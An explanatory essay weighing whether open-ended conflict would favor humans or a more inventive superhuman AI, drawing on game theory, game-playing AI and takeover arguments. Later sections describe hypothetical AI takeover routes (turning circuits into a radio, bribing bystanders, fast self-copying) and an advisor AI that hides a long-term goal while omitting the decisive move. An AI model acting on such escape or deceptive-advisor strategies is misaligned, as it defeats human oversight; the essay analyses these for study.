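# Whether open-ended conflict favors humans or a more inventive AI

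## Closed games, open conflict and what it means to change the rules

AI systems play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) far better than any human, and they have beaten top professionals at poker and fast computer strategy games. People who worry about AI sometimes see these victories as a preview of a conflict between humanity and a much smarter machine. A common reply is that a war, or any serious struggle for power, has no fixed rules, and either side may do something the other never thought of. People disagree about whether that freedom would help the humans or the machine.

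Chess has a closed rule set. Its rules specify every legal move and its effect, the players know them in advance, and they don't change during play. The action space of a contest is the set of moves available to a side, and in chess anyone can work it out from the rules. A real conflict has an open action space, which no participant can list in full, so unforeseen moves are always possible. Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) make nearly the same distinction between "closed-world" and "open-world" games in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*. In a closed world, a chess program may encounter a bishop move it has never seen before, but never a new piece with its own way of moving.

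### What a game-playing system starts with

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself chess, shogi and Go without studying human games. Its designers still gave it a good deal of help, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

AlphaZero had a complete list of possible moves. Its designers encoded every chess move as one of 4,672 possibilities (64 starting squares times 73 ways of moving from each) and set the probability of any illegal move to zero, so the program only had to choose the best of the legal ones. It also had an exact simulator. Because the program contained the rules, it could work out which position a sequence of moves would lead to, whether the game was then over and who had won. During training it ran 800 such simulations for each move.

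AlphaZero could lose a training game of chess without lasting harm and start another, and it played 44 million of them in about nine hours. Each game ended in a clear score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, which the program used to correct its estimates of who was ahead. After this training, it played 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and lost none.

A general or a head of state has none of this in full. There is no list of possible moves. Simulators exist for parts of a war, such as the flight of a shell, but none can reliably predict whether an ally will stay loyal. Nobody can restart a war, and military exercises cover only what their planners thought of. The score is the least clear of all. Some conflicts end in plain surrender, while others end with both governments claiming victory, or with a winner who regrets what it lost.

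The lack of a simulator matters less than it seems. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that planned without being given the rules. It learned an internal model that predicted only what was useful for planning: the next reward, the promising moves and the likely winner. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. So a game-playing AI does not have to be told how its world works. But MuZero could learn this way because it met the same unchanging rules over and over, and its best Atari results took 20 billion frames of play. The serious gaps in a real conflict seem to be the lack of a fixed list of moves and of endless free practice.

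### Three ways to change the rules

"Changing the rules" is a loose phrase, since open conflict has no rulebook. Here it means making a move outside what the opponent took the contest to be, whether or not the move breaks a law. War does have laws, but they do not make it a closed game, because they cannot undo the damage from a forbidden weapon the way an arbiter can undo an illegal chess move.

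One way to change the rules is to use a method the opponent did not foresee. Suppose an army holds the only bridge over a river and feels safe, but the enemy crosses at night on rafts made of barn doors. The method is new, but the goal and the participants are the same as before.

Other moves change the contest itself by bringing in new allies, stakes or commitments. For example, a ferry company about to go bankrupt in a price war with a richer rival might sell a third of its shares to the town that owns the harbor. The rival's price cuts would then hurt its own landlord, so it would have to consider its relationship with the town as well as fares.

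A side can also refuse the contest. If a fleet sails up to a port every morning and offers battle, the ships inside can stay at anchor until the autumn storms force the fleet to go home.

These moves have different requirements. Using unforeseen means takes inventiveness and usually some handiwork. Altering the contest requires someone else's consent, so persuasion and trust matter a lot. Refusing takes little cleverness, but the side that refuses must be able to survive without fighting, and its opponent must be unable to force a fight. A claim that humans, or machines, are "better at changing the rules" may therefore be true of one move and false of another.

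Researchers have created small versions of such changes in the laboratory. Thai and colleagues use a variant of Monopoly in which a player may suddenly be able to ask another player for a loan, or to stay in jail as long as they like for a fee. The experimenters change the rules, and the program has to notice and adapt. In a real conflict, the opponent makes the change and can time it to do the most harm.

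### Games in which nobody has thought of everything

Ordinary game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, has trouble with open conflict because it assumes that every player knows every possible move. The economist George Shackle complained in 1972 that this assumption excludes surprise, which he called "the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war". Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, quotes the complaint and tries to answer it with a branch of game theory that economists and computer scientists have developed since the early 2000s.

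The central idea is unawareness, which differs from ordinary uncertainty. A card player who doesn't know which card her opponent holds is uncertain, but she can list the possibilities and put odds on them. If it has never occurred to her that the opponent might swap the deck, she is unaware of that possibility and puts no odds on it, not even low ones. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes this as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

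Feinberg (2020), in *Games with Unawareness*, models unawareness by replacing the single textbook game with a collection of games. One describes the contest as Alice sees it, another as Bob sees it, another as Alice thinks Bob sees it, and so on. Each player picks the best reply within the game she perceives. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, do something similar for games played move by move. They also generalize the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In their version, a player has a separate strategy for each game she might take to be the real one, and each strategy must be a best response within that game. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists. Hypergame theory, a parallel tradition, also gives each side its own version of the conflict. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025)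 illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not recognize scissors as a possible move.

A small example shows the value of surprise. A defender has one patrol and two mountain passes to watch. Each night the defender picks a pass at random and the attacker picks one too, so the attacker gets through half the time. Neither side can improve on this. If the patrol favored one pass, the attacker would use the other.

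Now the attacker finds a third route, a goat track the defender doesn't know about. The defender never patrols it, so the attacker always gets through. The defender still expects to stop half the raids, which is correct for the two-route game the defender has in mind.

Suppose the first raid reveals the track to the defender. The defender now spreads the patrol evenly over three routes, and the attacker succeeds two times in three. With one patrol and *n* equally good routes that both sides know, the attacker's chance is 1 − 1/*n*. The track added 50 percentage points to the attacker's chances while it was secret and adds about 17 once it is known. It still helps because the same patrol has more ground to cover. A fourth route would add about 8 points once the defender knew of it. Until then it would work every time, so an attacker who keeps finding new routes faster than the defender learns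 of them never has to accept the lower odds.

The arithmetic does not inherently favor attackers or machines. The goat track helps only an attacker who can climb, and the defender can have ideas too. If the defender thinks to string a wire with bells across one route while the patrol watches another, the attacker's chance falls to one in three, lower than before anyone found the track.

The defender's change of plan is an example of what Schipper calls discovery. Learning rules out possibilities a player already had in mind, whereas discovery adds some she had never considered. In his example, an employer can do a job herself or delegate it to someone she believes has two possible actions. She delegates, and he takes a third action that is best for him and leaves her with nothing. Having played once, she no longer sees the game as she did before, so the next time she does the job herself,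 which is in effect a refusal to play.

Thinking of more moves than the opponent is not always an advantage. Feinberg gives a case in which Alice has a third action that she believes is secret. She expects Bob to make a certain choice because he sees only her other two actions, and she plays the secret one to exploit that choice, expecting a payoff of 4. But Bob knows about the action and knows that she thinks he doesn't, so he prepares for it and she gets 0. If both had known that the action was not secret, she would have received 2.

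Real ignorance on the other side can also get in the way. In a game from Halpern and Rêgo, one player can take a sure payoff of 1 or hand the move to a partner. If she hands it over, she gets 2 if the partner has thought of the move that is best for both of them, and 0 otherwise. If the partner is unaware of that move with probability *p*, handing over is worth 2(1 − *p*) on average, so she should do it only when *p* is below one half. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2007), in *Unawareness, Beliefs and Games*, call the general pattern "the tyranny of the unaware". A player with a narrow view does not react to possibilities she cannot conceive of, so everyone with a wider view has to plan around her.

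In a middle case, a player suspects that her opponent has a move she cannot identify. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual" move to her model of the game and assigning it her best guess at how bad the outcome would be. They say that a country in this position during a war might be more willing to make peace overtures. A defender who suspects there is a track he hasn't found cannot guard it, but he can keep a reserve behind the passes. Humans facing a machine they believed to be cleverer than themselves would probably be in this position too.

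### What the two sides disagree about

Optimists about human prospects hold that AI's victories show skill within rules set by others, and that losing humans could step outside those rules by cutting the power, finding allies or refusing to play. Their critics answer that thinking up moves outside the rules is a mental skill. If a machine is better at thinking in general, an open action space gives it more room to use that advantage, especially in what the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls rich domains, which are too large to search fully and too poorly bounded for anyone to rule outcomes out. Since humans and AI could both act outside the rules, the disagreement is about which would benefit more, and whether a side would first run short of ideas or of the means to carry them out.

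Arguments on this subject often treat two questions as one. The first is whether today's game-playing systems would transfer to war. As whole systems, they almost certainly would not. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing AI, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. A system that cannot transfer between board games will not transfer to a battlefield, and such systems often perform poorly after much smaller changes to the rules of their own game.

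Some abilities of game-playing AI might still carry over to open conflict. In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, a survey of such systems, the defense analyst Scharre (2023) argues that their specific algorithms and tactics would be no use in real combat, but that their speed, precision, coordination and calculated risk-taking could be very valuable. He points to a dogfighting competition in which an AI pilot beat an experienced human 15–0, partly with head-on gunshots that pilots are forbidden to attempt in training because they risk a collision. The contest took place in a simulator, which allows restarts and gives a clear score.

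The other question is whether a general superhuman agent, a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks, would do well in open conflict. Such an agent would not be built by giving it a fixed list of moves, as AlphaZero was given 4,672 for chess. AlphaZero's inability to command an army is therefore weak evidence that the agent would do badly. Its chess record is also weak evidence that the agent would do well, because AlphaZero never had to work out what the moves were. The fact that players can be surprised even under fixed rules does seem relevant to both questions. Halpern and Rêgo observe that chess players know every move and still miss most of the consequences, and Scharre recounts a legal move by the Go program AlphaGo that so stunned the champion Lee Sedol that he left the room.

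By definition, a general superhuman agent thinks better than humans do, but it doesn't necessarily have soldiers, factories or hands, or a way to practice a war millions of times before fighting one. The optimists and their critics mainly disagree about how far better thinking can make up for not having these.

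## The case that open conflict favors humans

People who expect open conflict to favor humans have different reasons. Several military scholars hold that skill at games does not carry over to war. Some biologists and philosophers hold that no machine can invent anything truly new, so humans would always have moves that a machine lacks. Others accept that machines may become far cleverer than people but doubt that this would help much in a struggle that lasts for years. Each of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

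### Skill at games and skill at war

A record of winning games is poor evidence about winning wars, because war has no fixed list of moves and doesn't allow unlimited practice. Scharre accepts most of this argument, although he thinks AI's unusual style of play will help armies. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a team of programs that won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 online games of *Dota 2*, a strategy game. Whenever the game's developer added a character or an item, the researchers had to perform what they called "surgery" on the system. Scharre expects such brittleness to be a serious handicap against a real enemy, who can make much larger changes than these.

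Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, put the argument in economic terms, dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, and judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Suppose a program at a checkpoint estimates a 10 percent chance that an approaching truck carries a bomb. By a simple calculation, the soldiers should fire only if letting a bomb through is more than nine times as bad as shooting an innocent driver. A better program can improve the estimate, but people have to decide how bad each mistake would be.

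Machine learning has made prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes judgment more valuable, because decisions need both. They expect automation to work well where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in military logistics, and humans to keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are poor and people disagree about the goals. They consider automation dangerous when goals are clear but data are poor, because a weapon with exact orders may still pick the wrong target.

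Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that if AI becomes good at solving one problem, a shrewd enemy will try to pose a different one, for instance by corrupting training data, spreading disinformation or dividing allies. This should worry people who think open conflict favors humans too, because an army that relies on human judgment gives its enemy a reason to attack that judgment, and a machine could do so by spreading disinformation. Goldfarb and Lindsay call human judgment a liability as well as a strength because it becomes a target.

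Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, approve of a point Goldfarb and Lindsay make in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) about the dogfighting competition that impressed Scharre. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that the AI pilot had become so used to complex threats that a simpler one fooled it. Hunter and Bowen's own argument is that machine learning relies on induction, which extends a pattern from past cases to the next one, while command in war requires abduction, which is reasoning from a surprising fact to an explanation for it. If smoke has risen from a village every morning for a hundred days, induction predicts smoke tomorrow. When there is none, a good commander may guess that the villagers have fled because they know of an attack. Hunter and Bowen think more data and computing power cannot turn induction into abduction.

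That claim seems too strong. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points to research on abduction in AI that goes back to the early 1990s. Current language models also readily suggest that the villagers fled, along with several other explanations. Even if the model has only extended patterns in text, the commander would still have the hypothesis.

Hunter and Bowen also see undecidability as a large obstacle for AI. A problem is undecidable if no step-by-step procedure gives the right answer in every case. Their example is the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, whose rules let players build a simple computer out of the cards, so no program can always determine who will win. But human players can't always determine it either, so undecidability gives them no obvious advantage.

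The best reply to the transfer argument is that it concerns a different kind of AI from the general superhuman agent that the optimists' critics have in mind. Goldfarb and Lindsay attribute the recent boom in AI to better prediction, not to progress toward surpassing the human mind. Hunter and Bowen limit their claim to "narrow" AI and say in a note that general AI exists only in science fiction. Neither pair tries to show that a general superhuman agent would command badly.

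The distinction between narrow and general AI has also become less clear since they wrote. A single language model now writes software, drafts plans and answers questions about law and medicine, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate copy for each board game. Some military writers have applied the argument to the newer systems. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts possible courses of action for commanders, and argues that purely mathematical models do not capture the uncertainty and friction of war. This may well be true, but human planners also use simplified models.

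How much skill carries over may also depend on the kind of war. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the two sides in a war, unlike chess players, do not have the same pieces or moves, and in a limited war both sides hold back some of what they could do. This restraint makes a war a little more like a closed game. Both sides would presumably show less restraint in a fight over whether humans or machines control the future.

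### Whether a machine can invent anything

A more ambitious argument applies to every possible computer program, including a general superhuman agent. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, build it around affordances. An affordance is a use that an object or situation offers to a particular agent, as a step offers a way up to someone who can climb. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

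1. An object has indefinitely many uses, and nobody can list them all in advance.
2. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not tell anyone that its corner will crack a coconut.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from a fixed stock of objects, properties and relations, which Roli and colleagues call its ontology.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot find a use that its ontology does not already contain or imply.
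5. Organisms do find such uses. They have to keep themselves alive, so they have goals of their own, and these make some features of the world matter to them.

They conclude that general intelligence is impossible for anything equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

They argue that a body with sensors would not help. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. Moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp, or it might tip the block over or push it to the left. The robot cannot tell that the first discovery is useful and that pushing the block left is not. If success takes several such steps, the robot has no sign that it is getting closer until the coconut breaks, so it depends on luck.

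If this argument were sound, it would strongly support the optimists. Humans could keep discovering moves from an endless supply that machines would never be aware of. A person with an unusual idea and simple materials, such as wire, could therefore always surprise a machine, however clever it was.

The weak step in the argument is the inference from "nobody can list the uses" to "an algorithm cannot generate them". Nobody can write out all the whole numbers, but a one-line program can produce any of them. Nobody has listed all the sentences of English either, yet people produce new ones every day. Roli and colleagues anticipate this reply. They compare a program to a box of Lego bricks, which can be combined in a vast number of ways, but only in the kinds of ways the bricks allow. They say that if a child also has sticky tape and a cutter, the possibilities are no longer of any predefined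 kind.

Language models cast doubt on that comparison. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments. The number of possible answers 100 fragments long is roughly a 1 followed by 470 zeros. The model does not store a list of these answers. It calculates how probable each fragment is as the next one, picks one and repeats. The vocabulary is as fixed as a box of bricks, but any use that a person could describe in a short English paragraph is among the possible answers, including uses for tape and cutters. A fixed stock of parts therefore does not stop a program from describing a new use, though the program still has to find a good one among so many useless strings.

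Roli and colleagues concede that a planning program could find the coconut trick if it were given the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that striking a breakable object against such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. They treat this as an exception because somebody would have had to supply those facts. But training on a large share of everything people have written supplies an enormous number of such facts, without anyone having to choose them for the coconut problem. It also gives the model some information about which properties tend to matter for which purposes, which the robot lacked.

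They reply that in machine learning the designers still choose the data and the measure of success, so the program never chooses its own goal. That may be so, but an AI can invent ways to reach a goal that someone else gave it. If it is told to get an army across a river, it can test ideas against that goal whether or not it cares about the outcome.

Roli and colleagues argue that mathematics takes insight that no algorithm can supply, and quote Andrew Wiles, who compared doing mathematics to stumbling through dark rooms until he found each light switch. But as early as 2024, AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students.

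They could reply that the solutions were always implicit in the rules of mathematics. They say something similar about chess programs, whose moves surprise people only because people cannot calculate as far. But that distinction hardly matters in a conflict. If attackers cross a river on rafts made of barn doors, it doesn't help the soldiers guarding the bridge that the rafts were implicit in ideas the attackers already had.

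Roli and colleagues call "quite serious" a related objection that observers may be unable to tell a sophisticated imitation of an organism's behavior from the real thing. They answer that their theory explains more about living things, such as how organisms repair themselves. They do not name a practical task at which the imitation would have to fail.

It is also unclear whether humans escape the limit. Roli and colleagues admit that a formal model can always expand to include a new behavior, and say only that the expansion never ends. Humans never finish it either, since they too think of new uses one at a time. The argument's remaining point is practical. Some uses depend on properties that nobody has written down, and finding those properties requires handling the object.

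Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). As Rapaport reconstructs their case, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behavior. The brain is a complex system, whose behavior depends on its long history and does not settle into averages. They say nobody can model such a system well enough, because the predictions diverge from reality exponentially fast. They conclude that human-level AI is impossible, and therefore so is AI that surpasses humans.

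Rapaport replies that they confuse two meanings of "cannot". They may have shown that no known mathematics can model the brain fully. To show that no future mathematics could, they would need a proof like the one showing that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. They cite that proof as an example of impossibility but offer no comparable one. They appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support their claim that a suitable revolution in mathematics will never come.

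He also denies that AI needs a perfect model of the brain or of the world. People drive cars, hold conversations and fight wars with very incomplete models, and a balloonist who tried to follow every atom of gas would fly worse. Landgrebe and Smith count it as a failure if a machine cannot understand a pun, but Rapaport remarks that such a machine "might still 'rule the world'".

Their specific predictions have not aged well. They wrote that developers could not even begin to collect enough data to train a network that would respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models now converse on almost any subject, though they make mistakes, and developers built them without emulating a brain.

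### Diminishing returns to cleverness

Landgrebe and Smith are right that small errors in a model of a complex system can grow very quickly, which limits anyone who plans far ahead. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman use that fact in a more modest argument. In their November 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they accept that machines will one day far outperform all of today's humans in many fields, but doubt that this would let a machine seize control through long, intricate strategies.

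One argument that open conflict favors humans depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal yields something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as making a country richer over a generation, requires a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has been carried out. Taking over the world is a long-term goal in this sense.

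Barak and Edelman sketch a curve, not plotted from data, to show why cleverness should matter less for long-term goals. As a forecaster looks further ahead, the unavoidable error grows, and so does the skill needed to make the best possible forecast. Eventually the error levels off, and beyond that point the cleverest forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb. Their main example is weather. Elaborate computer models are most useful for forecasts days to weeks ahead, but for a date next year it is hard to beat the seasonal average.

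Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every week. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would then extend the forecast by only about ten weeks, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. If wars and politics behave like this, an AI could be vastly better informed than its human opponents and still predict events only a little further ahead.

Barak and Edelman add that long-term strategists would be hard to train. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions, any of which might lead to a dead end, useful feedback becomes exponentially rarer as the series grows. With a 1 percent risk of failure at each step, a plan of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time, but a plan of 1,000 steps succeeds only about once in 23,000 tries. A general can't make that many attempts, as AlphaZero could when learning board games.

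They also offer some evidence about people. Dal Bó and colleagues compared Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests with their later occupations. The scores are on a scale where 5 is average and two points are one standard deviation.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
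| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

The heads of the largest companies earned about three times as much as the doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman reason that if fast, accurate thinking were the key to leadership, companies and voters would pick leaders from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average, which they plainly don't do.

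The table supports a weaker conclusion than that. If the heads of large companies are three standard deviations above average in overall fitness for the job, and cognitive scores have a correlation of 0.28 with that fitness, these executives would score about 0.84 standard deviations above average, which is almost exactly what the table shows. The scores are therefore consistent with cognitive skill helping leaders moderately, alongside nerve, charm and good connections. Scores also rise with company size, even though larger companies presumably need longer plans and involve more people. The table covers a narrow range of human ability, so it can't show what happens far above that range. A general superhuman agent would by definition also be better at most of the mental skills that an army test leaves out, such as reading an opponent in a negotiation.

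Barak and Edelman are also skeptical about some of those skills. They point out that an advantage in intelligence can achieve little, as anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows. This is a fair warning about moves that depend on someone else's consent, but an AI could communicate with humans much more easily than humans can with dogs, and it could bribe some of them.

One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one strategy with a large advantage, so the essay would have to rule out all such strategies. Another questioned the essay's division of labor, in which scientists think short-term and leaders think long-term. The mathematician Richard Hamilton laid out a program for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed it, and many executives think mainly about the next quarter.

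An actor can also win a long conflict without a long plan, by making a good move, seeing what happens and planning again. If it has a 52 percent chance of winning each of a thousand independent even bets, it will come out ahead about nine times in ten without forecasting the final result. Real conflicts seldom offer a thousand independent bets, and one disaster can outweigh many small gains. But where small advantages do accumulate, Barak and Edelman's curve limits a cleverer opponent much less.

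Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose first rule for forecasters is to work on questions of middling difficulty, where effort helps most, and to skip those that a rule of thumb can settle or that nobody can answer. A clever combatant could apply the same advice by choosing moves whose results will show within weeks, where better forecasting still helps, and leaving the distant future to chance.

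Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term work still looks useful. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering (SWE), forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at jobs that take people years or even decades, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. It forecast 90 percent reliability only for jobs that take hours or days. By Barak and Edelman's definition, even a huge job is short-term if people can easily check the results, whereas a strategy for war is hard to check even if the war is brief.

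### Humans with AI tools

Barak and Edelman also argue that humans would have AI of their own in such a conflict. Even if humans let no AI set long-term goals, they could use systems with short-term goals to write code, find weaknesses and design defenses. To win, an AI with long-term goals would have to be more powerful than humanity equipped with these tools, which is much harder than being more powerful than humanity today.

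The essay compares a firm run entirely by AI with one led by a human who has AI engineers and advisors. Barak and Edelman expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage, because the human-led firm's AI engineers would do most of the work in which AI excels. They suggest that humans could similarly use AI for security, both to produce more software with mathematical proofs of its safety and to monitor other AIs with short-term systems. In *State of AI safety* (2026), Barak, by then at OpenAI, wrote that capabilities were improving exponentially and that models could monitor other models, but also that systems remained vulnerable to deliberate attacks and that society was not ready for AI.

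Chess offers a less encouraging precedent, which Barak and Edelman mention in a note. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would contribute nothing. If strategy in open conflict resembled chess, human leaders with AI advisors would have to either follow advice they did not understand, which would in effect put the machine in command, or reject it and lose the benefit. Another essay in War on the Rocks describes this problem for commanders who receive "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies" from an AI.

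Barak and Edelman reply that checking an idea is usually easier than finding it. Physicists took generations to discover quantum mechanics, but students now learn it in a few years. Barak and Edelman accept that the only explanation for a queen sacrifice may be an enormous tree of moves, but they doubt that such plans work in a world full of accidents.

The argument that open conflict favors humans may well hold for rule changes. Some are hard to think of but easy to understand, such as crossing a river on barn doors or selling shares to the town that owns the harbor. If most good rule changes are like this, humans would not have to be as inventive as the AI they faced, provided they had an advisor of comparable ability, enough time to consider its suggestions, and the means to carry them out.

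They would also need the advisor to be on their side. Barak and Edelman say that AI systems built for short-term goals cannot, by design, aim to take over the world, though they allow that training might produce long-term goals by accident. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* argued that a system might acquire some long-term goal during training and then behave well because good behavior served that goal. Such an advisor could give sound advice for years and leave out the one move that mattered, and its users would not know anything was missing.

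## The case that a more inventive AI would be the better rule-changer

Yudkowsky expects humans to have this problem with any opponent that thinks much better than they do, whether or not they rely on it for advice. The opponent would think of moves that had never occurred to them, and a more open-ended conflict would allow more such moves.

### Rich domains

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to find all the best ones by searching, and if what we know about how it works doesn't let us easily prove that some event can't happen or some goal can't be reached. Richness depends on who is searching, so tic-tac-toe may well be a rich domain for a three-year-old.

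Chess, as an abstract game, meets the first condition much better than the second. Nobody can search it fully, but anyone who knows the rules can be sure that White will never have ten queens. Yudkowsky arranges examples on a spectrum that runs from tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as purely logical games, through real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the internet, to the real world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after Go because it includes the players and the room they are in.

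Someone who wants to win a real game of chess has options that no chess rulebook covers. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an unfinished entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky wrote for, lists a dozen. A player could exploit her opponent's psychology, annoy him, or make him forget something. She could bribe him with candy or a promise to let him win later, drug him, or shoot him. She could switch the pieces while he looks away, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that he seems to have cheated. More strangely, she could make badly designed circuits act as a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter agent there that rearranges the world so that she appears to have won. Finally, she could get what she wanted from winning in some other way, which is close to not playing at all.

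Most people could think of nearly everything on this list, and a chess program could not physically offer candy. The radio is the strongest example for Yudkowsky's case, because few people would think to guard against it. But not every physical connection gives an AI a usable move. Throwing a pebble on Earth very slightly changes the gravitational pull on the moon, but Arbital treats this as probably useless even to a very clever AI, because the AI could not isolate any effect to control.

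Tic-tac-toe shows why the size of the domain might matter. A perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because that person can play perfectly too. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that this limit disappears if the perfect player is a computer that can turn its transistors into a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent. A superior intelligence soon exhausts a small domain but has more to find in a larger one, although whether larger games widen the gap between strong and weak players is an empirical question.

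Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. In the strong form, they would not recognize a winning strategy even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century might understand cooling a house with river water, but he could not tell from a sketch that an air conditioner would cool it, because he would not know the physics behind it.

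None of this implies that the AI would win. Yudkowsky concedes that an AI could surprise people while being less competent than they are, by searching a part of the domain that they find difficult. The Arbital entry claims only that people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are about as simple as reporting which mathematical statements have proofs.

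### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to lose

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose sixth chapter is titled *We'd Lose*. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) reports that they compare humanity to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. They expect a superintelligence to find strategies in areas of science that humans have not reached, to think thousands of times faster than people and to copy itself in minutes.

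Their figure for speed comes from a rough calculation in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If a computer needed 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one firing, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) notes that in the book's fictional takeover, an AI no smarter than a moderately gifted human genius outcompetes humanity, largely because of speed and copying.

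Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how the AI would win. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* they point out that a person playing the chess program Stockfish can easily predict the result without being able to predict its moves. But people are confident about Stockfish because it has a long record of beating humans at that same game, and no such record exists for open conflict between humans and a superhuman AI.

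In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares call one player efficient relative to another if the weaker player cannot predict any of the stronger one's mistakes. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen makes mistakes against the engine Stockfish, but an ordinary player could not point them out unaided. An AI that was efficient relative to humans in open conflict would probably have anticipated any trick they could think of, such as cutting its power. Yudkowsky and Soares add that efficiency takes a very large gap in skill, since a moderately better player still makes blunders that the opponent can see. Even an AI that anticipated a move might be unable to stop it, just as a chess player may see checkmate coming five moves ahead and have no way out.

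In the comparisons with cavalry and air conditioners, the winners have centuries of accumulated knowledge that the losers lack, but they are not obviously better at thinking. Barak and Edelman make a similar point about Newton, who in their view surpassed Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more predecessors' work, not because he was cleverer. The comparisons therefore show that a large lead in knowledge is decisive, but Yudkowsky and Soares still need to show that better thinking could produce such a lead quickly enough to matter.

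### What more ideas are worth

"More inventive" can mean several things. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) treat the search for new products as a series of random draws. A firm can discard its bad ideas, so its success depends on its best one, which improves with the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. A side in a conflict likewise needs only one rule change that works, although trying a bad one may do it serious harm.

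A toy model with invented inputs can illustrate how much having more ideas would help. Suppose the value of ideas for rule changes follows a normal distribution, and each side uses its best idea. On average, the best of 10 ideas is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85 above. A thousand times as many ideas therefore puts the best one only 2.5 times as far above the mean. Raising the value of every idea by one standard deviation would help about as much as going from 10 ideas to 100.

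The number of ideas matters far more if a few are worth vastly more than the rest, as in a heavy-tailed distribution. In one example, a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the chance that an idea is worth more than *x* is 1/*x*², so one idea in a hundred is worth more than 10, and one in ten thousand is worth more than 100. The value of the best of *n* ideas grows roughly with the square root of *n*, so having a hundred times as many ideas makes the best one about ten times as good. Yudkowsky's rich domains are presumably closer to this case. Tic-tac-toe is at the other extreme, since it has only nine opening moves and anyone can consider them all.

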